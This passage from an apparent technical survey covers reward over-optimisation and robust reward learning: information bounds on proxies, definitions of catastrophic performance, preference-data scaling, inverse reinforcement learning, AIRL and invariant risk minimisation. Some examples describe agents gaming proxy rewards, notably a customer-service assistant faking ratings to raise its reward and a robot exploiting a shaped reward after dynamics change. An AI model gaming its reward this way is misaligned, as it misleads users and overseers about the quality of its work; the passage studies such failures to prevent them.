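The other assumption, that the true reward is independent of what is attainable, is less restrictive than it may seem. The theorem allows ordinary behaviour to lead mostly to good outcomes, as long as good outcomes are not over-represented among all those a capable agent could reach. If the assumption failed, so that only one outcome in a hundred were safe overall but nine in ten attainable ones were, optimising even an uninformed proxy would give an average true reward of 0.9 and pass the threshold.

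There is some reason to expect a connection. Marklund and colleagues point out that past human activity makes the present state of the world informative about what people want, and that people want oxygen because they evolved on a planet that has it. Buildings, machines and laws also limit what an agent can do, and people designed many of them to make bad outcomes harder to reach. The assumption becomes more plausible as agents become able to get around these limits.

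### A little information and light optimisation

A companion result covers proxies with far less information than the bound requires. Let P₀ be a random choice among the policies that look best to someone with no information about r or the environment. The agent maximises λ times its expected proxy reward minus the KL divergence from P₀, so a larger λ means harder optimisation. If the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in true value, then for any positive number of bits, some proxy within that limit and some λ give an expected true reward above V₀.

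The proof uses the proxy r̂ = ηr + w, where w is independent noise and η is small enough to meet the limit on information. As λ increases from zero, the expected true reward V(λ) starts to rise at the rate

$$\frac{dV}{d\lambda}\Big|_{\lambda=0}=\eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi\sim P_0}J(\pi)\big],$$

where J(π) is the expected true reward of policy π. The noise is as likely to favour a good policy as a bad one, so under very light optimisation its effects cancel and only the contribution of ηr is left.

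The improvement can be tiny. Suppose P₀ contains two policies, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and η is 0.1. The rate is then 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so λ = 0.1 raises the expected true reward from 0.5 to only about 0.5025. The penalty also confines the agent to the policies in P₀, since any other policy has infinite KL divergence. If one policy looks best from the start, P₀ contains nothing else and the result doesn't apply. A weak proxy can help someone choose between options that already looked equally good, but the theorem doesn't establish how far beyond those options an agent could safely go.

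### When poor performance is catastrophic

A true reward below the safety threshold might mean a broken vase or a ruined city. Marklund and colleagues propose a scale with two reference points. Baseline value V^∅ is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value V^⊥ is the expected return of a course of events that is unrelated to human preferences. More exactly, it is a random sequence of states that is independent of the true reward and has the simplest distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

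$$V\;\le\;\eta\,V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)\,V^{\varnothing}.$$

η is near 0 when the agent leaves the world slightly worse than the baseline, and reaches 1 when the result is no better than an arbitrary state of the world.

They calculate both values for a 48-by-48 grid whose edges wrap around. The designer wants to be near one random square and far from another. People have already moved the state fairly close to the good square and will keep moving it closer if no agent arrives. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from further improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, because the good and bad squares are equally likely to be anywhere. An agent whose expected return is 3.9 or less is therefore 0.5-catastrophic.

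Because the grid example doesn't involve a real catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues also consider Minecraft, a computer game in which players can spend years building a city. A twelve-symbol program can fill every cell with a random block. This would destroy the city, which would be catastrophic but still much better than the worst case, such as a city of giant spiders for a player with a phobia of them. They argue informally that no program that short could describe anything like a city the player wants. They acknowledge that the ideal city could have the shortest description in a specially constructed programming language, but they regard such languages as pathological.

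The worst case matters because other definitions use it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* discusses one from *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which studies when an agent with a catastrophic value function can pass an imperfect alignment technique. In that definition, a full catastrophe is performance equal to the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues object that this describes an agent trying to do harm, whereas the usual concern is an agent that does harm while pursuing something else.

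They first tried a different lower reference point, the orthogonal value, which is the return of a highly competent agent with a goal unrelated to human preferences. They dropped it because it depends on what such an agent would do in a given environment, which isn't obvious. The primordial value in the information bound has the same weakness. Under the bound's assumptions the two values agree, because every outcome chosen without information about r has the same expected reward. Outside those assumptions they can differ, and the orthogonal value then gives an independent standard for whether an agent with an uninformed proxy would be catastrophic or merely unhelpful.

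### Preference data and the KL budget

Aouad and colleagues calculate how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. Their model is similar to the one behind the information bound, but it sets separate limits on the amount of data and on how far the policy can move.

The possible answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer admissible with probability p. The dataset compares M pairs of answers, and whoever picks the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the prompt. A policy then chooses an admissible answer, with a KL divergence of at most K nats from a base policy that ignores the rewards. Its expected gain over μ satisfies

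$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The two limits have separate proofs. For K, the starting point is a general inequality for any two distributions P and Q and any function f:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)+\log\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{f}\big].$$

Let P be the optimised policy, Q the base policy, and f = t(r − μ), where r is the chosen answer's reward and t is a positive number. Because the reward is normal under the base policy, the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

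M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are admissible. Any answer outside these comparisons has an expected reward of μ whatever the labels are. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws, whose expected maximum exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers uses the M comparisons and ranks all of those answers. Choosing the highest-ranked admissible answer then gives a gain of about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))) when K is large enough. Since log √M is half of log M, the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2 for large datasets. The gain grows in the same way with noisy labels, because each answer's share of wins still ranks the answers well once there are enough comparisons.

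Even in the most favourable case, p = 1, large gains require very large datasets. A gain of three standard deviations requires at least 45 comparisons, a gain of five at least about 134,000, and a gain of six at least about 33 million. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the bound on the gain by a factor of only 1.37. The formula also suggests letting the policy move by a K of about log(pM), so ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 more nats.

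To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to the peak gold scores from their gold-model experiment. In each setting, they trained ten proxies on different numbers of comparisons and optimised against them with either best-of-n or tilting. Tilting reweights a prompt's 8,192 sampled answers according to the closed-form solution of the KL-penalised objective. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains, for four of the ten settings.

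| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noise-free | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 4B | Noise-free | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

Across all ten settings, the R² of the √(log M) fit ranged from 0.947 to 0.992. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M, which fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels and couldn't distinguish it from log M for the smallest.

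Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) and log M are hard to tell apart, because a plot of one against the other deviates from a straight line by at most 4% of its total rise. The choice between them changes forecasts only modestly. Another thousandfold increase in data would add 0.85 times the improvement seen so far under √(log M), and 1.11 times under log M.

The gold scores weren't exactly normal either. Aouad and colleagues found that they were skewed towards low values for all four prompts they looked at. They haven't yet tested the formula with human preferences or with policies they train.

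The formula with p = 1 also conflicts with the experiment. Best-of-8,192 uses about 8 nats, so K would become the tighter limit after about 1,500 comparisons. The peaks should then have levelled off, but they kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. For the formula to describe the whole range, p would have to be about 0.5% or less, but Aouad and colleagues fitted a and b freely and didn't estimate p.

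The model's proxies and the real ones differ more deeply in how they generalise. In the model, an answer outside the dataset has an expected reward of μ whatever the labels are, so choosing among new answers would gain nothing. The real proxies were tested on new prompts with new answers, and they did produce gains, because they had learned features of good answers that carried over. Aouad and colleagues use p as a stylised stand-in for this, treating it as the overlap between the answers that suit different prompts. The model therefore leaves out the learning of features that remain good guides to the true reward, which is what would make a proxy hold up under a shift.

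## Rewards that stay correct when the environment's dynamics change

The delivery robot in the first section had a reward model that favoured fast driving, which failed on a wet floor. A reward for the parcel's arrival would have stayed correct there. But both rewards fit the simulator data, so that data alone may not show which one a reward model has learned.

Researchers have studied this problem mainly in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that explains an expert's demonstrations. That reward can then train a new policy in a new environment, whereas a copy of the expert's policy could only repeat the expert's original behaviour.

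### Why many rewards fit one expert

A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. To learn more from demonstrations, researchers often assume that the expert also values randomness in its own choices, with a bonus of λ per nat of entropy. Such an expert sometimes takes every action, but takes better ones more often:

$$\pi(a|s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda},\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

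T(s'|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. V(s) is the best value the expert can get from s, including the entropy bonus, and Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a first. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

Long enough demonstrations reveal π and T but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that any function of the state can replace V, and that each choice gives exactly one reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. With 100 states and four actions, a reward has 400 values. The policy has only 300 independent probabilities, because the four in each state add up to 1, so 100 values remain free. The expert's choices show which actions it values, but not whether an action is rewarded immediately or leads to states where the reward comes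 later.

### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to change a reward without changing the optimal policy, known as potential-based shaping. It uses a function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replaces the reward with

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Each step pays the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and charges the potential of the state it leaves. If Φ is bounded, these terms cancel over a long run:

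$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

The total shaping reward depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. It therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, and the original and shaped rewards are unhackable in that environment.

Shaping can fail if someone writes the shaped reward as a function of states and actions and the dynamics later change. Suppose an agent chooses between action L, which leads to state A, and action R, which leads to state B. Reaching A gives a reward of 1, reaching B gives 0, and the episode ends one step later. There is no discounting, and the potential is 5 at B and 0 everywhere else. The shaped reward is then 1 for L and 5 for R, followed by −5 when the agent leaves B. If the dynamics change so that R ends the episode at once, the agent still receives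 the 5 but never the −5.

| Environment | Action | True return | Return under the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | L | 1 | 1 |
| Original | R | 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Changed | L | 1 | 1 |
| Changed | R | 0 | 5 |

In the changed environment, the agent never leaves B, so it keeps the 5 and prefers R. If the designer had calculated the shaping term from the state that actually followed, R would have earned the potential of the final state, which is 0, and the agent would still have preferred L. The failure occurs because a reward defined on actions has each action's old destination built into it.

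### Rewards that depend only on the state

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) call a learned reward disentangled if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every transition function in a given set. Having the same optimal policy is the weakest of the four kinds of agreement in the first section, but here it has to hold in many environments.

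Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, like a reward for being at a certain place, then a learned reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must also depend only on the state. This is because in an environment where every action has the same effect, all actions are equally good under the true reward, so a learned reward that was higher for one of them would change the optimal policy.

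The theorem as stated also covers rewards that depend on the next state, which is too broad, because a shaped reward calculated from the actual next state keeps the correct optimal policy under any dynamics. The counterexample uses a reward defined on states and actions, and the theorem holds for rewards of that kind.

A state-only reward can still be wrong. If a state-only reward r' explains the expert's policy, then some function f satisfies

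$$r'(s)-r(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')\mid s,a]-f(s)$$

for every state and every action. The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the average of f over the next states can't depend on it either. When each action has a certain outcome, f must therefore have the same value at all the states that the agent can reach from s in one step.

The decomposability condition extends this to the whole environment. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and links can form chains. If chains connect all the states, f is the same everywhere. The learned reward then equals the true reward plus a constant, so it is correct under any dynamics.

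Suppose instead that a robot on a checkerboard has to move to a neighbouring square at every step. White squares lead only to black ones and vice versa, so no chain connects the two colours. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 10 from the reward of every black one leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged, because stepping on a white square and then a black one adds 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. (Cao and colleagues use the same construction in a proof.) But a later robot that can stand still may stay on a white square and collect an extra 9 per step. If the first robot had also been able to stand still, each square would have led to itself as well as to its neighbours, which would have linked the two colours.

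### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues' algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), learns a reward and a policy together. A classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability that a move came from the expert rather than from the policy:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a|s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma\,h(s')-h(s).$$

The function g is the candidate for the true reward, and h is there to absorb any shaping. Training starts with a set of expert demonstrations and an untrained policy, then repeats four steps:

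1. Run the policy and record its moves.
2. Train g and h so that D is high on the expert's moves and low on the policy's.
3. Reward each of the policy's moves with log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s).
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning method.

When the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs one half for every move, which means that f = log π for the expert's policy. If each action has a certain outcome and λ is 1, the earlier formula for the reward gives

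$$\log\pi(a|s)=r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

This has the same form as f. If the dynamics are also decomposable, g must equal the true reward and h must equal V, each up to a constant. The developer can then use g alone to train a policy in another environment.

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state. The state-only version recovered this reward, while a version whose reward could also depend on the action learned a shaped reward. When the transition matrix changed, the state-only reward produced an optimal policy, but the shaped reward produced a policy only slightly better than acting at random.

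In a second experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in a maze by going around a wall, on the left during training and on the right during testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that depended on actions encouraged the agent to take its old route, which the wall now blocked.

In a third test, the expert was a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs, so it had to learn a new way to move. The table shows average scores over five runs. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that evaluates whole trajectories instead of single moves. GAIL copies the expert's policy without recovering a reward.

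| Method | Score with two legs disabled |
|---|---|
| Policy copied by GAIL | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states and actions | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states only | −43.4 |
| AIRL, reward on states only | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs, but it scored only 41% of what it did with the true reward. GAN-GCL's poor scores are weak evidence about transfer, because it also performed badly in the original environment.

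Restricting the reward to states can also reduce performance. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward on states and actions and 892 with a state-only reward when the environment didn't change. A state-only reward can't, for example, directly penalise an agent for the effort of an action.

### Conditions on the transition matrix

Fu and colleagues' proof requires f to have the same value at all possible next states. But when actions have random outcomes, the equation above only requires the *average* of f over the next states to be the same for every action. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states. The first and third each lead only back to themselves, and the middle one leads to each of the three with equal probability. f can differ between the three states even though the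 middle one links them.

They propose replacing decomposability with the condition

$$\mathrm{rank}(P-I)=|\mathcal{S}|-1,$$

where P is the transition matrix under the optimal policy, I is the identity matrix and |𝒮| is the number of states. They claim that when this condition holds and γ is close to 1, AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant. In a follow-up, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that large environments almost always meet the condition. If P is a large random matrix, P − I almost certainly has exactly one singular value equal to zero, and the rest are close to 1.

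But the condition isn't sufficient, because P averages over the actions and so drops the requirement that the equation hold for each action separately. The checkerboard robot meets the condition if it sometimes takes each available move, but nobody can recover its reward up to a constant. So showing that most large environments meet the condition doesn't show that AIRL's rewards transfer.

A sounder condition compares the actions directly. Subtracting the equation for one action from the equation for another removes the unknown difference between the two rewards:

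$$\sum_{s'}\big[T(s'|s,a_1)-T(s'|s,a_j)\big]\,f(s')=0\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every other action } a_j.$$

If the matrix of these differences has rank |𝒮| − 1, only a constant f solves the equations. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) credit Cao and colleagues with this condition for identifying a state-only reward from a single expert. The condition correctly rules out the checkerboard. It also rules out environments where all actions have the same effect, since an expert's choices there give no information about the reward.

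### Rewards that depend on the training policy

Besides the condition on the transition matrix, the theory assumes that the discriminator is optimal everywhere. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, argue that a reward taken from a discriminator also depends on the policies it was trained against. Late in training, the policy resembles the expert, so the discriminator is trained only to distinguish good behaviour from slightly better behaviour. Neural networks often get worse at earlier tasks when they train on new data, so the discriminator may no longer identify bad policies. Because a new policy trained from scratch starts out bad, the reward may train it towards the wrong behaviour.

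Fu and colleagues had noticed this effect in their own experiments and, to reduce it, also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds. Luo and colleagues instead combine discriminators from many stages of training into one reward. They also train encoders to remove information about the next state from the discriminator's input, so that the reward can still depend on actions but less easily on the dynamics. Removing too much could discard useful information, such as the agent's present location, which also helps to predict its next one.

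Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, tested whether learned rewards could train a new policy from scratch in the original environment. Their method learns a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state. New policies trained on its rewards reached 82% to 102% of the expert's return on four simulated movement tasks. They tried AIRL's reward on only one task, where the new policy reached −3% of the expert's return. But their version of AIRL had itself reached only 19% on that task, so the low score could mean either that AIRL's reward depends on the policy or that AIRL never learned the reward properly.

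Ni and colleagues implemented AIRL with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning method that adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that SAC is unsuitable for learning the reward because it leaves a term in the learned reward that depends on the policy. Their proof assumes that the expert maximises reward alone while SAC also maximises entropy. If both maximise the same objective, as in Fu and colleagues' proof, the extra term disappears. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' experiments on five pairs of environments, learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC worked nearly as well as training on the true reward, while learning the reward with SAC gave poor results.

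### Experts in several environments

If experts with the same reward act in different environments, a developer may not need to assume a state-only reward. Each expert's behaviour fits a different set of rewards, and the true one has to be in all of them. With two experts, the formula for the reward gives two expressions for the same r(s,a), and setting them equal gives

$$V_1(s)-\gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_1[V_1(s')\mid s,a]=V_2(s)-\gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_2[V_2(s')\mid s,a]+\lambda\log\frac{\pi_2(a|s)}{\pi_1(a|s)}.$$

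Here 𝔼₁ and 𝔼₂ are averages over the next state in the first and second environments. The unknowns are the values of V₁ and V₂. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 equations for 200 unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments, or the experts' discount factors, differ enough, the solution determines the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues show that they differ enough exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank 2|𝒮| − 1. This is one less than the number of unknowns because the constant can't be determined from behaviour.

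In 100 random environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required. The test also succeeded on a 100-square grid where two experts moved with different amounts of random noise. In practice, developers have to estimate the transition probabilities, and a small error can change the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter version of the test that requires a margin proportional to the estimation error.

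If part of the state is exogenous, meaning that the agent's actions don't affect it, no number of experts can identify the full reward. For example, a bonus for sunny days would not change any decision, so no demonstrations could reveal it. The ambiguity is harmless while the agent can't influence the weather, but if a later agent could, a proxy's bonus for sunny days would start to affect its decisions. A trading program faces this problem with market prices if its trades become large enough to move them.

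A developer doesn't always need the full reward, though. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with the first two experts gives an optimal policy in a third environment exactly when observing an expert there would add no information about the reward. They tested this on a grid with exogenous wind. Four experts with different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal policy for any other wind pattern, even though the reward remained ambiguous.

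In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, the matrix of coefficients had rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. The two experts faced productivity shocks with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. Even so, every reward consistent with their behaviour gave an optimal policy when the standard deviation was 0.6. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, capital and investment), the two experts' behaviour was enough to identify it exactly.

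A developer can run this test before deployment, but only with a model of the new environment's dynamics. All these results also assume that the experts choose optimally, apart from a known preference for randomness. Rolland and colleagues show that other preferences for randomness can replace entropy, but they leave open whether those preferences describe real people better than entropy does. Later work adds invariance penalties to AIRL to make use of several training environments.

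### What the guarantee covers

AIRL's guarantee applies when the dynamics change but the states are familiar, and the true reward depends only on the state. If the true reward can also depend on the next state, demonstrations from one environment reveal much less about it. Suppose an action leads to state X with 90% probability and to state Y otherwise. A reward of 1 for reaching either state has the same average as a reward of 0 for X and 10 for Y. The demonstrations depend only on the average, so they can't distinguish the two rewards. If the environment changes so that X and Y are equally likely, the first reward still averages 1 but the second averages 5.

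Skalse and colleagues call this kind of ambiguity S′-redistribution. It explains their result in the first section that, when a change alters the outcome of every action, a reward that fits the old data perfectly could rank policies in the new environment in any order.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to states outside the training data. Cao and colleagues note that nobody can identify the reward of a state the expert can't reach, because the expert makes no choices there. A learned reward still gives such states a score. In Fu and colleagues' maze and ant experiments, g was a linear function, so its scores for unfamiliar states extended the trend from familiar ones.

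Over-optimisation in language models often involves unfamiliar states. When a model writes a single answer, the dynamics never change, because each new token extends the text, but the texts the model writes do change. In the four-answer example, a reward could be right about A, B and C under any dynamics and still give D the highest score.

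## Learning a reward that holds across several training environments

AIRL protects a reward from changes in dynamics by making it depend only on the state. A developer who can't justify that restriction may have data from several sources, called environments, such as different countries, groups of labellers or experts. A feature that predicts the true reward equally well in all of them may keep doing so in a new one, but there is less reason to trust a feature whose predictive power varies.

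*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) turned this idea into a training objective. The paper starts with the example of a classifier trained mostly on photos of cows on grass and camels on sand, so it fails to recognise a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photos stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference shows that the link between grass and cows isn't stable. Developers usually shuffle all their data together, which destroys this information.

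### A cause, a reward and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues' linear example has a cause X₁ with variance v, a label Y equal to X₁ plus noise of variance v, and an effect X₂ equal to Y plus noise of variance 1. All the noise is normal and independent, and v differs between environments. For a customer-service assistant, X₁ might be how well it solves a problem, Y the customer's satisfaction (the true reward) and X₂ the rating the customer leaves. The best linear prediction of Y is

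$$\hat Y=\frac{1}{1+v}\,X_1+\frac{v}{1+v}\,X_2.$$

| Predictor | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Mean squared error at v = 1 | Mean squared error at v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for v = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Best for v = 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Best for both, pooled equally | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| X₁ alone | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

As v grows, the cause X₁ explains satisfaction less precisely and the rating X₂ becomes more useful. A regression on X₂ alone is also unstable, with a weight of 0.67 at v = 1 and 0.89 at v = 4. Only the regression on X₁ alone gives the same weight, 1, in every environment. But it has larger errors than the pooled predictor in both environments, so ignoring the rating makes predictions less accurate if the distribution doesn't shift.

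Suppose a developer uses the pooled prediction as a proxy reward, and the assistant can raise a rating by 10 points without changing the customer's satisfaction. The proxy rises by 7.1, but the true reward does not change. If the proxy were X₁ alone, faking the rating would not raise it.

The pooled proxy also rewards honest work. Solving a problem better by one unit raises satisfaction and the rating by one unit each, so the proxy rises by 0.29 + 0.71 = 1. Faking one unit of rating raises it by 0.71. An assistant with limited effort therefore does better by faking ratings only if faking a unit takes less than 71% of the effort of solving a problem better by one unit. Filling in a form with five stars usually takes less effort than that.

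### The objective and its relaxation

Let Φ be a function that turns an input into features, w a predictor that uses those features, and Rᵉ the average loss in environment e. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The outer level minimises the total loss. The inner level requires w to be the best predictor for these features in each environment separately. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary training on the combined loss. With squared error or the usual classification loss, the constraint means that the average label for a given feature value is the same in every environment where that value occurs.

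Because every constraint contains a minimisation of its own, the problem is hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues' practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty for any environment whose loss would fall if someone rescaled the prediction:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

In the linear example, take the prediction aX₁ + bX₂. Its penalty in an environment is zero when

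$$v\,\big[(a+b)(1-a-b)+b(1-b)\big]=b^2.$$

Only the left side changes with v, so if the equation holds in two environments with different values of v, both sides must be zero. This forces b = 0 and then a = 0 or a = 1. Setting a = 0 predicts zero for everything and has the higher loss, so as λ grows the solution approaches X₁ alone.

The best-known test is Colored MNIST, in which a network must tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random and coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. IRMv1 reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a network that saw only greyscale images.

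### Guarding against the worst environment

Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss in the worst training environment. In the linear example, v = 4 always gives the larger error, so this method chooses weights of 0.2 and 0.8, relying on ratings even more than pooled training does. Some versions subtract a baseline from each environment's loss so that noisy environments don't dominate. This can change the weight on ratings, but only between 0.5 and 0.8. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under technical conditions, any such solution also satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising some weighted average of the training losses. Robust optimisation protects against new mixtures of the training environments, but not against an environment where someone fakes the ratings.

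Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, point out that the loss on a mixture of environments is an average, so it can't exceed the loss on the worst single environment. They also analyse a proposal by Krueger and colleagues to extend beyond mixtures by allowing slightly negative weights on environments. In the linear example, weighting the v = 4 environment by 1.5 and the other by −0.5 raises the predictor's weight on ratings to 0.85. Because the two environments differ in v, extrapolating from them prepares the predictor for a larger v but not for fake ratings.

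V-REx, another proposal from Krueger and colleagues, penalises differences between the environments' losses, whereas IRM looks for a stable relation to the label. In the linear example, X₁ alone has a stable relation to the label, but its loss varies between environments. The losses are equal only for the prediction X₂ alone, which has an error of 1 everywhere, so a strong V-REx penalty would pick the feature that the assistant can fake.

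### Experts as environments

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) applies the IRM penalty to inverse reinforcement learning, with different experts as the environments. The researchers assume that all experts pursue the same task but also have their own preferences, such as a favourite route. If a developer pools the demonstrations, the learned reward may favour the most popular route as well as the goal.

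In small worlds, their model gives a run ξ a probability proportional to exp(ψᵀφ(ξ)), where φ(ξ) lists the run's features and ψ their weights. The penalty for expert e then becomes

$$\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim D_e}[\varphi(\xi)]-\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}[\varphi(\xi)]\,\big\|^2,$$

the squared gap between that expert's average features and the model's. If one expert always takes a certain corridor and another never does, the model can't match both on a corridor feature, so training pushes the feature network away from it. Reaching the goal is common to all the experts and incurs no such penalty.

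Ovinnikov and colleagues first tested this on a grid where three groups of experts walked from the bottom left to the top right by different routes. The paper gives the group sizes as 400, 25 and 3 demonstrations in a figure caption and as 40, 10 and 1 in the text, but in both cases most demonstrations follow one route. The learned reward overfitted to the demonstrations without the penalty, but took the different routes into account with it. They judged this by looking at maps of the reward, so the test doesn't measure how much a new policy would gain.

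The larger test used five robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. For each robot, the researchers took ten demonstrations from trained policies and varied them by adding random noise to an action with 30% probability. They learned rewards with AIRL, GAIL and a maximum-entropy method called MEIRL. They then perturbed the robots' physics and trained new policies from scratch on each learned reward. The table gives the true reward of those policies after a change in body mass, averaged over five training runs. "Smoothness" is a penalty on abrupt changes in the reward as its input changes.

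| Reward learned with | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, no penalty | 581 | −3 | 78 | 2,046 | 4,452 |
| AIRL, smoothness | 1,194 | 3,388 | 3,383 | 4,389 | 1,789 |
| AIRL, invariance | 1,880 | 4,163 | 3,335 | 4,478 | 5,108 |
| GAIL, no penalty | −746 | 328 | 1,638 | 886 | 123 |
| GAIL, smoothness | 221 | 553 | 1,832 | 1,404 | 77 |
| GAIL, invariance | 230 | 1,173 | 2,637 | 2,366 | 550 |
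| MEIRL, no penalty | −67 | 169 | 3 | −177 | 56 |
| MEIRL, smoothness | −365 | 917 | 1,045 | −335 | 1,001 |
| MEIRL, invariance | 153 | 2,520 | 2,351 | 1,372 | 3,100 |
| Expert demonstrations | 3,168 | 3,565 | 3,120 | 4,341 | 4,774 |

The invariance penalty gave the highest average in 14 of these 15 comparisons, and in 55 of 60 when the tests with altered joints, motors and friction are included. It made no significant difference while the reward was being learned in the original environments, so the benefit appeared only when the reward was used to train a new policy under changed physics.

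The margin is less certain than the count suggests. With AIRL, the smoothness penalty's improvement over no penalty is slightly larger than the invariance penalty's on Hopper, nearly as large on Half-Cheetah and about four-fifths as large on Walker2d. The results also vary a lot between runs. For example, GAIL's score of 550 on Humanoid has a spread of ±1,692. Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the penalty strength separately for each robot, from four non-zero values for invariance and two for smoothness. When results are noisy, trying more values tends to produce a higher best score even if the method is no better. The researchers name this tuning as the method's main limitation, and a developer who didn't know the true reward couldn't use it to tune the penalty.

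The experiments used random noise to represent experts with different preferences. Noise imitates such experts poorly, so it isn't clear which spurious features the penalty removed. The experiments also used SAC, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues found to be a bad choice for learning AIRL rewards, so the AIRL baseline may be weaker than it needed to be.

### How many environments are enough

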